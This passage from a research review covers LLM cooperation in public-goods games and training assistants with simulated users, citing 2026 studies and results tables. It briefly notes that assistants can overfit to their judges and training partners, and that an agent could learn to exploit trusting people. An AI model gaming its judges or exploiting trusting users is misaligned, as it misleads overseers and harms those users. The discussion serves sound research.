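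Contributions made after the outcome is settled are a cleaner test, since they can no longer help anyone. With partners that always gave 4, Grok 4.20 contributed 16.2 units on average after the group had already reached the target. With partners that always gave 0, Qwen3-235B contributed 12.1 units after the target was out of reach. The other three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, wasted at most 1.1 units. Some of the waste could come from arithmetic errors, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

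Most models reacted to their partners but did not find the best reply. For every model except Grok, differences between the three scripts with constant contributions explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much the model gave, while the level of risk explained very little.

None of the scripts tests reciprocity. One script copies the group, but one player can't change that script's contribution. If the model gives 0 or 4 while the others give 2, the average each script uses is 1.6 or 2.4, which rounds to 2. A script that withheld contributions after a single player's defection would show whether the models can learn that cooperating benefits them.

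A model that succeeds with copies of itself can fail with other partners. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in all 60 of their games by each contributing almost exactly an equal share. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually gives nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini copies' strategy fails if one partner contributes even slightly less than its share.

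### Training with one simulated user

Developers often train conversational assistants with a language model playing the user. Most of the training tasks are not social dilemmas, because the user and the assistant share the goal of completing the task. The experiments therefore show how much an agent can depend on one training partner, but not whether it will learn to cooperate when cooperating lowers its own reward.

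In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) call the central problem "simulator collapse". A language model that plays the user tends to repeat its most typical responses. The assistant then learns narrow strategies that work on those responses but transfer poorly to other simulators and to real people.

Simulated users can also make a task too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on a set of customer-service tasks with different users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models playing the user. Such models are trained to be helpful and explicit, while real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative.

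In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), the success rate of agents trained with fully informative users fell by about 11 percentage points when the user began withholding information. Agents trained with users who withheld information did not show a similar loss when tested with fully informative ones. With the paper's own method, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 84.1% of the time with fully informative users, compared with 82.3% for an agent trained with such users. This evidence comes mainly from one benchmark, and all the users were simulated.

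### A test with real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared user simulators as training partners while keeping the starting assistant, the reward and the learning algorithm the same. The assistant had 3 billion parameters, and every simulator was built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simulator followed an instruction to play a user, and another also received a persona, such as an impatient user. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a third on messages that people had sent to chatbots.

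The table shows the scores out of 100 that language-model judges gave the assistants with each simulator. The final column is a held-out test for every assistant, with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from a later period.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-play | Tested with role-play and personas | Tested with tuned simulator | Tested with second tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
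| No simulator (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play and personas | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Tuned simulator | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-playing user and the one trained with the tuned simulator score almost the same when tested with the plain role-playing user. Their scores differ by nearly 10 points with the held-out simulator, a gap that testing with only the role-playing user would not have shown.

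Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to complete writing tasks with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the starting assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the tuned simulator to the starting assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

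Tests with the held-out simulator ranked these three assistants in a similar order, but they showed a gain of about 12 points from role-play training, while people saw no overall improvement. The judges may explain part of this gap, because the same two models had supplied the reward during training. An assistant can overfit to its judges as well as to its partner, so a good test should replace both. The difference in tasks could also matter, since the human study covered only writing.

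### Fidelity, variety and co-training

The three main ways to reduce dependence on one simulated user are to make the simulator more realistic, to make its behaviour more varied, and to let it learn alongside the agent.

The study with real people is the strongest evidence for realism. A larger role-playing model did not substitute for human data. On a separate benchmark of real user requests, replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-playing model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one made no significant difference to the assistant it trained. Enlarging the tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the trained assistant's win rate over the starting assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%.

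Phan and colleagues also found that a better frozen simulator improved transfer. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, people's own accounts of what they were thinking, and 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request. An agent trained with this simulator performed better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user on all nine test simulators, none of which had been a training partner. A suitable frozen partner can therefore teach skills that transfer.

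Both experiments changed the variety of the partners' behaviour as well as its realism, because real people behave in many ways. Suh and colleagues suggest that the tuned simulator helped by exposing the assistant to a broader range of behaviour.

The sampling method that Yu and colleagues tested comes closer to isolating the effect of variety, because it makes the same model's behaviour more varied without training it on human data. The simulator generates several possible responses with their probabilities, and the method draws one at random. This raised success with held-out partners by up to 9% over ordinary training with one simulator.

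Their other remedy, co-training, raised success by up to 14%. The agent trains with a population of simulators that are also learning, so it can't settle on a strategy that works on only one of them. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain with real users. But co-training both adds partners and lets them change, so comparing it with a single frozen simulator doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the simulators' learning. A population of varied frozen simulators would be a better control.

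These results don't carry over directly to social dilemmas. Cooperation is worthwhile there because of how the partner responds to defection, so a realistic simulator of a trusting person could teach an agent to exploit trusting people. Training with difficult partners isn't enough either. Training with users who withhold information prepared agents for more helpful users, but a learner that trains only with constant defectors has no reason to learn the cooperation it would need with tit-for-tat.

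Variety has more support, because random scripts seem to have helped Weis and colleagues' learners cooperate with each other. Co-training carries the greatest risk, because two ordinary learners in a social dilemma often teach each other to defect, whereas an assistant and a user can both benefit as they learn. Changing partners regularly may reduce this risk, as it did in Merrill and McAvoy's varied populations.
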